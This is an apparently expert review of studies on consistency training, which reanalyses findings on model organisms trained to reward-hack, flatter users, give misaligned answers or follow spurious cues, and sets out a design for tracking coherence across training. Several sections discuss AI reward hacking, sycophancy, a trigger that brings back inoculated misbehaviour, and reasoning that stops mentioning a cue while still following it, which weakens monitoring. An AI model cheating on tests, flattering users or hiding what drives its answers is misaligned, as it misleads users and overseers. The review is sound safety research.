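The 108 organisms come from training five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on four faults, with five random seeds per fault, and two 70-billion-parameter models on the same faults, with one seed per fault.

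| Fault | Training examples | Test | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 examples of exploiting a flawed test | 24 tasks that the model can cheat on | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 examples of risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems on which the user is right | Similar problems on which the user is wrong | 78% |
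| Spurious correlation | About 2,000 restaurant reviews in which "ambiance" goes with a positive rating | Reviews that break the pattern | 40% |

Two of the seven methods were BCT and ACT. The other five generate labels.

| Method | Label |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The response with the highest average log-probability out of three |
| Diverse decoding | The response that a separate ranking model prefers out of three, each generated by a different procedure |
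| Multi-view | The plain response, kept only if it matches a step-by-step or structured one |
| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft |
| Self-rewarding | One response, with the model's own score for it written in front |

### Results by fault

The table shows how often each fault became less common.

| Fault | Five label-generating methods | ACT and BCT | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
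| Reward hacking | 53% of runs | 98% | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 64% | 95% | 72% |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 23% | 25% |

The paper's overall figure for reward hacking, 63%, depends heavily on ACT and BCT. With the label-generating methods alone, reward hacking fell in 72 of 135 runs, which is about what a coin flip would give. (Africa and Mani count 602 runs in total, but their tables add up to 682, because ACT and BCT had 80 runs each.)

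Sycophancy fell in 25% of runs, but the other 75% may include runs in which it stayed the same as well as runs in which it rose. An organism that already agrees with every wrong answer can't get worse, so its runs count against the method unless sycophancy falls. The significance tests compare each share with 50%, which makes sense only if few runs stayed the same.

The table compares the methods by their average change in percentage points, excluding the 70B models. The last row is a control that trains the model on its most likely response to each prompt.

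| Training | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
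| Greedy self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

For diverse decoding, Africa and Mani also report that reward hacking fell by an average of 21.5 points and in 74% of runs, instead of 27.7 points and 80%. Both pairs of figures seem to be right, because the larger ones cover only the 25 runs on smaller models, and reward hacking fell in 20 of those. Adding the two runs on 70B models, where it rose, gives 20 out of 27, or 74%.

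Diverse decoding was also unusual in using an outside model to rank the responses, so its large effect on reward hacking may come more from that model's preferences than from consistency.

The even larger effects of ACT and BCT may come from damage to the models. After this training, the models scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that can no longer do a task may also be unable to cheat on it. The accuracy figures need checking too, because the same 482 label-generating runs average about 52% on MMLU in a table grouped by method and about 33% in another grouped by base model. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the results are poor evidence that ACT or BCT can safely remove reward hacking.

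### Whether picking the best response spreads a fault

Africa and Mani prove a proposition about methods that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ shows the fault. If $S_{\max}$ is the highest of $k$ scores, the chosen response shows the fault with probability

$$P(\text{fault in chosen response}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big]$$

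Taking the best of several responses raises the score. If $\eta$ rises with the score, the fault becomes more common among the labels, and increasingly so with more candidates. If $\eta$ falls with the score, the fault becomes less common.

Suppose the fault appears in 60% of the responses in the top half by score and 40% of those in the bottom half, so a random response shows it 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three candidates comes from the top half unless all three fall in the bottom half, which happens one time in eight. The chosen response therefore shows the fault 0.875 × 60% + 0.125 × 40% = 57.5% of the time. With more candidates, the figure approaches but never exceeds 60%.

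In most of the organisms that the researchers checked, $\eta$ varied by less than ten points between the lowest and highest scores. For reward hacking in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it ranged from 47% to 56%. If it changed evenly over that range, picking the best of three would shift the labels by only about two points. Yet reward hacking in the 70B models rose by an average of 23 points, so this selection can't explain most of the increase.

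They single out one exception, reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and say its slope predicts amplification. But as they describe it, the higher-scoring responses cheated less often, so the proposition predicts suppression. Reward hacking did fall in that model, by 14.9 points on average.

They also varied the number of candidates from one to 16 on Llama-3.1-8B. More candidates didn't consistently help, and using one, which involves no selection, worked about as well as any other number. With self-rewarding, for example, reward hacking fell by 22% with one candidate and not at all with eight. These must be relative changes, because a companion table with the same starting rate of 22.78% includes a fall of 39%, which would be impossible in percentage points. Nearly all the changes are multiples of 1/41, and 41 out of 180 is 22.78%, so 41 of the organism's 180 responses probably involved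 reward hacking. The difference between one candidate and eight would then be only nine responses.

The proposition also has limits. It describes the labels, whereas the experiments measure the model after it has trained on them. It assumes the candidates are independent samples from one distribution, which isn't true of diverse decoding. In the main experiments, multi-view, self-refinement and self-rewarding don't pick the best of several candidates.

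### Separating self-generated data from selection

In the greedy self-training control, a model trains on its own outputs with no scoring, filtering or revision. Reward hacking fell in 14 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment fell in 16. Most of the consistency methods did no better, so ordinary self-training seems to account for much of their benefit. Diverse decoding was an exception, reducing reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the control in matched runs.

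Africa and Mani also conclude that selection or scoring causes the rise in sycophancy, since the control's average hardly moved, but this is less certain. Sycophancy fell in 30% of the control's runs, not much more than the 25% for the consistency methods. Self-refinement and self-rewarding had the largest average rises among the label-generating methods, although neither chooses among candidates. Both also sample at random, unlike the control, so randomness could explain part of their difference from the control.

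Multi-view is a cleaner comparison, because it uses the same kind of greedy response as the control but discards those that fail the agreement test. In matched runs, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did. That fits the earlier finding that filtering removes the occasional responses that would move a model back towards its earlier behaviour. But the p-value was 0.042, with no correction for the number of comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

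As another check, the researchers had an outside reward model pick the best of several responses from the model organism. Sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs, although the average rise was 1.5 points. Reward hacking fell in 13 runs and emergent misalignment in 15. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the model scoring its own responses.

Since selection explains so little, Africa and Mani suggest that the main cause is a shift in distribution, in which the labels as a whole differ from what the organism would normally write. As evidence, they replaced some of the labels for reward hacking with responses from other models. When half the labels came from the original 8B model, which never learned to cheat, the reduction doubled from 19.5% to 39.0%. When half came from a 70B model, it fell from 24.9% to 2.4%.

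The benefit of labels from an honest model is easy to explain, but it is less clear why labels from a stronger model would have the opposite effect. The two starting figures, 19.5% and 24.9%, come from the same procedure before any labels were replaced, so the gap between them is a rough measure of the noise. Distributional shift remains a plausible explanation, but the researchers reached it mainly by ruling out selection. A control that trains the model organism on ordinary, unrelated data would show whether the fault fades with any further training.

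### Whether brittle faults fade and stable ones spread

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which appear or disappear when the prompt or sampling changes, and amplifies stable ones. In their view, cheating takes different forms on different tasks, while agreeing with the user is a single strategy that works on all of them.

To test this, they compared the labels that an 8B and a 70B model wrote for the same prompts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. But the theory concerns one model under different conditions, and this test compares two different models. The reward-hacking prompts also cover many kinds of task, while the sycophancy prompts all ask for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Responses to such similar questions would probably look alike even from honest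 models.

The theory also doesn't easily explain the other two faults. Emergent misalignment faded, even though Africa and Mani themselves describe it as coherent and broad. The spurious correlation didn't spread, although it is a simple rule that a model can apply to any review.

A fault's initial frequency doesn't explain the results either. Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate, 76% and 78%, and sharpening alone would have made both more common. The idea that further training erases recently learned faults also isn't enough to explain the results, because the sycophantic models had learned their fault from only about 20 examples and should have been the easiest to correct.

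A direct test would measure how reliably each model organism repeats its fault across samples, wordings and answer formats before any consistency training, then use this to predict whether the training will make the fault more or less common. Without such a test, calling a fault "brittle" or "stable" mostly restates whether it became less common after training.

### How far the results apply to other models

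The rise in sycophancy under the label-generating methods comes almost entirely from one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The average rise across the five smaller models was about 4.1 points. Sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B rose by 19.8 points, which accounts for about 4.0 points of that average, so the average rise across the other four must have been close to zero.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, changed by −0.2 points. Africa and Mani infer that instruction tuning strongly protects a model against this effect. They may be right, but they compared only one pair of models, and at least two of the other three models appear to be base models too. A developer training an instruction-tuned model should still test for sycophancy, though these results give little reason to expect a large rise.

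The pattern partly reversed in the 70B models. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22. Spurious correlations, which had hardly moved in smaller models, fell by 25.5 points. The ten runs for each fault came from applying five methods to two organisms, with one seed each, so they are much less informative than ten independent runs. They still show that a developer can't assume a result from an 8B model will hold for a larger one.

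Consistency training also affected behaviour unrelated to the fault under study. StrongREJECT measures how far a model complies with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs.

In the main text, a higher score means more harmful, which matches how the benchmark works, but one passage in the appendix takes a higher score as safer and concludes that consistency training restored safety. On the main text's reading, 46.5% of the runs reduced the trained fault but increased harmful compliance. It's unclear why the score rose. The first phase may have left the model organisms too narrow to give useful answers to anything, so some of the rise could be recovered general ability. Even so, a developer who measured only the original fault would have missed the increase in harmful compliance.

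### Why BCT can raise sycophancy

BCT reduced sycophancy in ordinary models but raised it by an average of ten points in these organisms. Africa and Mani attribute this to the quality of the targets. An ordinary model usually responds well to the clean prompt, but a sycophantic organism may be sycophantic even there, and BCT then teaches it to respond the same way to the wrapped prompt.

The general point is right, but the example doesn't fit it. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the wrapped prompt, the user suggests 14 and asks whether that's right. The clean prompt contains no suggestion for the organism to agree with, so training it to copy its response to that prompt should make it less sycophantic, provided it can do the arithmetic.

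The way they matched the prompts may be a better explanation. According to the appendix, both BCT and ACT compared the two prompts over their overlapping endings, but these prompts end in different sentences. Training would have had almost nothing to match. If it lined up positions regardless of the words, it would have matched unrelated words. Matching unrelated words could easily damage a model, and the MMLU scores suggest that something did. A model that can no longer do arithmetic can't correct a user's mistake, so it may appear more sycophantic.

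The BCT evidence is also weak on its own, because sycophancy fell in seven of 20 runs, a result that could happen by chance. The ACT evidence is stronger, because sycophancy fell in only two runs.

### What happens after the first round

Each label-generating run had only one round, in which the organism wrote its labels, trained on them and took the final test. BCT and ACT made three passes over their data and, according to the appendix, recomputed the clean target at every step. Their targets may therefore have changed during training, but Africa and Mani compare only the start and end of training. So the study can't show whether a fault keeps growing when a developer repeats the training.

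Repeated consistency training could make a fault more common if faulty responses score higher than sound ones. Suppose a fault appears in 20% of responses, faulty responses always score higher, and the model learns its labels perfectly. Choosing the best-scoring of three responses as the label raises the rate to 49% after one round, 87% after two and nearly 100% after three. If faulty and sound responses score equally well, the rate stays at 20% in every round.

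The measured slopes were much closer to the second case. But even a two-point shift could add up over many rounds if the slope stayed the same, and training may change the slope. To monitor this, a developer can have a judge check a sample of candidates for the fault in each round, then compare how often it appears in high-scoring and low-scoring candidates. This comparison catches only the effect of selection, so the developer also needs to test the trained model.

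The study's conference listing has an earlier title, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, which describes the evidence better than the final title. One round of training can clearly change how a model behaves, but showing that a fault has become entrenched would take several rounds, or an attempt to remove it afterwards.

### Removing a trigger for misbehaviour

If a model misbehaves only when a known cue is present, BCT can use the model's responses without the cue as good examples to copy. Inoculation prompting creates this situation. A developer who has to train on harmful examples adds a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) saying that the model has a particular bad trait. Once the prompt is removed, the model tends not to show the trait, but restoring the prompt brings it back.

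In the forum post *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah tried to remove this trigger. They trained three models on harmful advice about extreme sports, finance or medicine, using a system prompt to inoculate them. Each model then answered about 200 prompts without the system prompt, and they trained it for one pass to give the same answers with the system prompt restored.

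For the models trained on extreme sports, BCT cut the share of misaligned responses with the prompt restored from 29–40% to nearly zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions reduced misalignment only partly, so extra training alone doesn't fully explain the drop. The reduction also held for paraphrases of the prompt and for indirect cues, such as asking the model to speak as an extreme-sports professional.

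This work is preliminary. The accompanying paper by Gautam and colleagues describes a test of eight questions with five responses each, or 40 in total. If none of the responses are misaligned, the model's true rate of misaligned responses could still be as high as about 7%.

The training may also have taught the models to ignore system prompts more generally. When told to be a "malicious, evil assistant", the original models gave misaligned responses 60% of the time and the trained ones 11% to 17%. That could make the models safer, but a reader of the post asked whether they might also ignore legitimate instructions. Gautam and Shah replied that the models might ignore instructions to give harmful advice, and said they hadn't tested for wider effects.

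Consistency training can also worsen the fault it targets. When Gautam and colleagues trained a model against frustration, all three methods that match internal states increased its signs of distress, but BCT did not.

### Reasoning that stops mentioning a cue

Developers sometimes look for sycophancy by reading a model's reasoning for signs that the user's opinion affected the answer. BCT can make this check less reliable because it trains the model to copy responses to prompts that didn't include the opinion, so those responses never mention it. A model could learn to leave the opinion out of its reasoning while still following it.

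*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* used BCT to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B to ignore an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on that cue and five others. On questions where adding a cue moved the answer towards the one it suggested, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. Training only on prompts without a cue didn't cause this drop.

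Chance may explain part of the drop in how often the models mentioned the cues. The test questions were so hard that the models got at most about a quarter of them right, so many answers probably changed at random. If BCT removes some of a cue's real influence, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining changes, and in those cases the model has no influence to report. This is less likely to explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, which mentioned the five new cues less even though BCT didn't significantly reduce their average influence on it.

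The researchers propose matching only how often the model gives the suggested answer. If it does so at rate $p$ with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ without it, each response to the prompt with the cue earns

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns +0.14. The reward ignores the reasoning, so the model loses nothing by mentioning the cue.

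The method reduced the influence of new cues about as much as BCT did for Llama, and more than BCT did for GPT-OSS-20B. The models generally kept mentioning the cues, but GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the cue used in training less often. The method needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses to each, or more than 16,000 in total.

Both models are small, and the researchers counted even an indirect reference to the cue as a mention. Still, a developer who has used BCT shouldn't treat the lack of a mention as evidence that the cue didn't affect the model's answer. Comparing many answers with and without the cue is a more reliable test.

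## Designing a study that follows coherence through training

Testing a model with and without a cue shows how the cue affects it at one point in training. To learn how repeated consistency training affects coherence, researchers have to run the same tests on the model many times during training, and on copies trained in other ways. They also have to choose and justify their own measures because, according to the survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), there is no standard way to assess consistency.

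### What researchers have compared so far

The best-known evidence that coherence grows comes from comparing different models. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Each pair was shown in both orders. The researchers then fitted a utility function, which scores every outcome so that the model should prefer the higher-scoring outcome in a pair. More capable models had firmer preferences, and the utility function predicted their choices better. These models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle was below 1%.

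Sharpening alone could produce part of that pattern. Suppose a model ranks x above y above z and picks the higher-ranked outcome 60% of the time in every pair. Its sampled choices form a cycle 24% of the time. If it picks the higher-ranked outcome 99% of the time, they form a cycle 1% of the time, although the ranking is the same. A study of consistency training should therefore also count the cycles that remain after taking the model's more frequent choice in each pair.

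A good fit to simple choices doesn't guarantee coherence elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utility functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average across seven newer models, but also that there was a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for amounts of money instead of choices. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would make that person indifferent to swapping them. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

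In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use "incoherence" to mean inconsistency between repeated attempts. They split a model's error into bias (the error of its average answer) and variance (the scatter around that average). Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, and they usually estimated it from at least 30 samples per question. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions but similar or higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions.

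Consistency training could lower error-incoherence while making a model less accurate. For squared error on sampled answers to a two-option question, error-incoherence equals the model's chance of answering correctly. If majority-vote training cuts that chance from 40% to 3%, error-incoherence falls from 0.40 to 0.03.

Neither Mazeika's nor Hägele's comparison follows one model through training. Models of different sizes start from different weights, and models from different developers also differ in their data and post-training. A smooth trend across 23 models may therefore not match how coherence changes in any one of them during training.

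Studies of successive checkpoints show that a behaviour can become more common and then less common during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints, for behaviours such as acquiring resources that would help with almost any goal. The rate of these behaviours was 25% after supervised fine-tuning, 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and 12% in the final release. Someone who compared only the first and last of these checkpoints would have concluded that training steadily reduced the behaviours.

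Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. In OLMo-3 7B, the model's tendency to abandon an answer when a user disagreed rose sharply when instruction data entered the training mix, before post-training began. Later training changed it by about 15 points or less. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. The two findings can both be right because the papers measured different behaviours, which is a good reason to define each fault before looking at the results.

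It is also hard to tell what causes the differences between published training stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calculates that, counting repeats, OLMo 3 7B saw 17 times as many training examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training, and Tülu 3 8B saw seven times as many. A difference between stages could therefore come from the amount of training instead of its objective. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) accordingly treats its comparisons between stages as observational. Researchers have to run the training themselves to isolate the effect of consistency training.

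### Stating a claim that can fail

"Consistency training improves coherence" is too vague to test. A better claim would be:

> After five rounds, majority-vote training has reduced the average negation gap on untouched claims by at least 0.05 more than unselected self-training has after the same number of steps.

The negation gap is the distance between $P(A) + P(\text{not-}A)$ and 1. The claim would fail if the gap fell by only 0.03. It would also fail if the gap fell by 0.08 in both arms, since that would suggest that fine-tuning in general, rather than consistency training, caused the drop. Researchers can also set a limit on harm, such as a drop in accuracy of no more than 2 points.

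Researchers should choose one main claim and run a small pilot to check that the measure they use to test it has room to change. Raw calibration error didn't have that room in the test that Sumit and colleagues planned.

But a pilot can make a method look better than it is. Sumit and colleagues screened training methods with one seed each and promoted those that raised AUROC by at least 0.03 over the standard loop without losing more than a point of accuracy. Training for a single pass met this rule with one seed, but its gain over three seeds was only 0.023. It is safest to leave the screening seed out of the final average, because the researchers picked the method for doing well on it.

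### Coherence probes that training never touched

If training rewards agreement across paraphrases, paraphrases of new claims test whether that agreement generalises, while negations, conditional probabilities and preferences test relations the model wasn't trained on. These tests should also use claims and subjects absent from training. If the same claim appears in training as a paraphrase and in the test as a negation, the model may pass because it has learned about that claim.

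A single agreement rate can't do this job. Consider three models that no one would want.

| Test | Says "yes" with certainty to everything | Gives 50% to everything | Holds coherent but false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases get equal probability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Accuracy when half the claims are true | 50% | 50%, by guessing | Can be far below 50% |

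All three get a perfect score on paraphrases, and only correct answers can catch the one with coherent but false beliefs.

In a preference test, a model that always picks "Option A" will make perfectly transitive choices if the researcher lists the outcomes in the same order every time, because the earlier outcome wins each comparison. Researchers can detect this position bias by showing each pair in both orders. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) found that transitivity tends to fall as the set being compared grows, so researchers should test every checkpoint on sets of the same size.

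The scoring formula can also change the result. Paleka and colleagues score a negation pair by the profit that a trader could guarantee:

$$V = -2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(\text{not-}A))} + \sqrt{(1-P(A))\,P(\text{not-}A)}\Big)$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to a statement and 0.55 to its negation, the negation gap is 0.05. The gap is the same for 0.99 and 0.06, but $V$ is nearly nine times larger. Because consistency training often pushes probabilities towards the extremes, $V$ could rise even if the gap stayed the same. Reporting both measures would show whether this had happened.

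Finally, the study needs a model whose coherence can still improve. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave one consistent answer across paraphrases on about 70% to 85% of questions, so paraphrase training could raise that share by at most 15 to 30 percentage points. Researchers should ask each probe question in a separate conversation, because Andrews and Sarkar found that asking related questions together nearly eliminated incoherence even without training.

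### The comparison arms

| Arm | What the model trains on | What the arm reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Nothing | Noise from repeated testing |
| Unselected self-training | One sampled answer of its own per question | Effect of fine-tuning on its own text |
| True labels | Correct answers to the same questions | Effect of fine-tuning with outside information |
| Fixed targets | Majority answers from the starting model | Effect of selecting for agreement |
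| Refreshed targets | Majority answers from the current model | Effect of feedback between rounds |

All the trained arms should use the same starting model, questions, learning rate and number of steps. If the agreement test discards half the answers, the unselected arm should train on a random half of its answers.

The unselected arm is the most important control. Without it, researchers would credit the agreement test with changes that training on the model's own text can produce by itself, as greedy self-training seemed to do in Africa and Mani's experiments.

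The fixed and refreshed arms should differ only in the age of their labels. In both arms, the current model should write new responses at every step. The researchers should score these responses against stored majority answers in the fixed arm and new majority answers in the refreshed arm. If the fixed arm also reuses old responses, they could cause a difference between the arms, as they may have done in the experiments by He and colleagues.

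This design needs little compute at a small scale. Sumit and colleagues ran about 35 five-round loops on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in roughly 40 hours on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, four trained arms with five seeds each, or 20 runs, would take about a day. Collecting several responses for each vote would add to that time.

### What to measure at every checkpoint

Researchers should test every checkpoint on the same items in the same format. They can then record the model's accuracy, its coherence on relations it was and wasn't trained on, and its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They can also record how far the model has drifted from a calibrated starting point, how well it handles unfamiliar inputs, and how often it shows a few named faults.

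Researchers should score coherence both on the raw probabilities and after adjusting each checkpoint to match the starting model's confidence, for example by entropy matching. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to a claim and 0.40 to its negation. These should sum to 1, so the gap is 0.10. Multiplying both log-odds by ten changes the probabilities to about 0.9998 and 0.017, and the gap shrinks to 0.02. The model appears more coherent only because it has become more confident. A factor of ten is realistic, since the starting model in Sumit and colleagues' experiments needed a temperature of about 10.5.

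A test of sycophancy needs a control for the extra turn in the conversation. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, so every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then either disagreed or said something neutral. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first stage of pre-training, the average chance that the model would abandon the supplied answer after the neutral remark was 46%. Without the control, researchers would have attributed those reversals to pressure from the user. The study should therefore measure sycophancy as the rate of abandoning the answer after disagreement minus the rate after a neutral remark.

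Storing every answer is useful because an average can stay the same while individual results change. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions the final Tülu-3 8B model would give way on under pressure. Using data from that model's earlier preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for the final model's answers without pressure, while using data from a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. A related model is therefore a poor substitute for an earlier checkpoint of the model under study.

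Response length can also affect coherence. Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence when models reasoned for longer, even on the same question. If training makes responses longer, researchers can test the same weights with and without written reasoning as a control, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) did.

Every test should come with a few very easy questions. Huang and Cai used a similar screen to mark checkpoints that couldn't follow the task. Easy questions can also reveal faults in the test itself. Sumit and colleagues had to discard a Bangla experiment because a default setting had cut the question out of 75% of the prompts that included a passage.

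### Checkpoints, seeds and stopping

Behaviour often changes early in training, and evenly spaced checkpoints can miss the change. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models on 550 prompts about topics such as immigration, testing a checkpoint every 100 or 500 steps. In one Llama model, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak in the first 9% of supervised fine-tuning.

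*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) saved checkpoints at steps 100, 350 and 1,250, then at wider intervals up to step 30,800. A 1,000-step consistency run could save them at steps 0, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 700 and 1,000, with an extra checkpoint at the end of each round. Late checkpoints also matter because majority-vote training can appear to work for hundreds of steps before it collapses.

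The researchers should name the main checkpoint in advance. If ten independent checkpoints have no real change and a standard error of 1.3 points each, the best will appear to have improved by about 2 points on average. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether the outcome depends on chance. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers 50 pre-training runs, measures agreement between seeds as well as performance. Measuring agreement would be especially informative for majority-vote training. If each run becomes consistent but the runs settle on different answers to the same question, the outcome probably depended on early votes. If all the runs settle on the same answer, the starting model probably favoured it already.

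Researchers should continue each run for a fixed number of steps even if its results level off. *EpiCaR* reports that accuracy and calibration typically settled after three rounds, but its training loop used labelled data. Without labels, a plateau may come before a decline. Researchers can still stop a run early to save computing time, for example if accuracy on a separate monitoring set drops by 20 points at two checks in a row. They should keep the failed run in the analysis and, if they use the Model Collapse Step, report when it collapsed.

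### How many items a study needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a much larger set that the researcher might have used. With 600 questions and 57% accuracy, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{600}} = 0.020$$

or 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 61%. If two checkpoints answered different sets of 600 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points. A 2-point change would tell us almost nothing.

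Testing both checkpoints on the same questions reduces the noise, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. For right-or-wrong answers, let $d$ be the share of questions whose result changes and $\Delta$ the net change in accuracy. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

Suppose 36 of the 600 answers go from wrong to right and 24 go from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 12 questions, or 2 points, and $d$ is 60/600, or 0.10. The standard error is 1.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +4.5, which still doesn't establish an improvement. If only 18 answers improve and 6 get worse, accuracy also rises by 2 points, but the standard error is 0.8 and the interval runs from +0.4 to +3.6.

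The table gives the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point change 80% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Comparison | Standard error with 600 questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, 4% of results change | 0.8 points | About 780 |
| Same questions, 10% change | 1.3 points | About 1,950 |
| Same questions, 20% change | 1.8 points | About 3,920 |
| Different questions for each checkpoint | 2.9 points | About 9,620 per checkpoint |

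Real models can change more than this. Between OLMo-3's supervised and preference-trained checkpoints, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* recorded a 13-point rise in the behaviour it studied. The model began to show the behaviour on 18 of the 76 tasks and stopped on 8, so about a third of the results changed. An exact test on those 26 tasks gives a p-value of about 0.08, so even a 13-point change could plausibly be chance in a test that small.

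Some measures rest on less data than they seem to. The most confident fifth of 600 answers contains only 120, so at 80% accuracy its standard error is 3.7 points. Asking 60 questions in ten wordings each also gives 600 answers, but if results for different wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.8, those answers carry about as much information as 73 independent questions, and the standard error rises from 2 points to 5.8. In one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error.

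Probabilities are more informative than right-or-wrong results. If the negation gap falls by an average of 0.03 across 600 pairs, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is only 0.006. Reading probabilities directly also removes the noise of sampling an answer. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce that noise. Doing so would also hide sharpening, because a model that always gives its top answer produces the same output whether that answer has a probability of 60% or 95%.

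Extra seeds help, but they can't replace extra questions. Suppose half the variance in the example with a standard error of 1.3 points comes from changes that every run shares, and half from changes specific to one run. Three seeds would reduce the standard error to 1.05 points, and no number of seeds could bring it below 0.9.

A smooth training curve can be misleading. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that every checkpoint is tested on the same questions, so the curve's wobbles don't show how much the results depend on which questions were chosen. In one paired comparison of two training runs, averaging five neighbouring checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Averaging could help in this study once training has slowed down, but early on it would blur the changes the study is looking for.

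A claim that accuracy stayed flat also needs evidence, because a result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small. To show that accuracy changed by less than 2 points, the researchers need a confidence interval that lies wholly within ±2 points. If 10% of answers switch between right and wrong with no net change in accuracy, the usual 90% interval is ±2.1 points with 600 questions, which is too wide, and ±1.2 points with 2,000.

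Testing many outcomes raises the risk of a false positive. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, can apply Holm's correction to every comparison. With five outcomes, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, the next below 0.0167 and so on, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. P-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20 would yield two significant results, although four are below 0.05.

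### Testing again after ordinary fine-tuning

Developers often train a model further before releasing it, so a study should check whether the effects of consistency training last. After the final checkpoint, the researchers can train every arm on the same instruction data in the same order and repeat all the tests. They should compare the arms again, because the extra training may also change coherence in the controls. If consistency training had an 8-point advantage over unselected self-training before this stage and a 2-point advantage after it, a quarter of the effect remained.

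The result is hard to predict from existing work. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed unintended habits that Tülu 3 models had picked up in supervised fine-tuning. Later training strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but the habits generally persisted. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on a standard dataset rarely changes the values set by supervised fine-tuning. However, one algorithm in their results raised support for the climate-change topic by 0.27.

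If a fault becomes more common during consistency training, the researchers can also try to remove it. They could train each arm on examples of good behaviour and count the steps needed to bring the fault down to a chosen rate. If a consistency-trained arm needed many more steps than a control that started at the same rate, that would be evidence that the fault had become entrenched.

### Interpreting the results

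| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Untouched coherence up, accuracy flat, confidence up | Sharpening, unless the gain remains at matched confidence |
| Coherence up only on trained relations | The model learned a particular kind of agreement |
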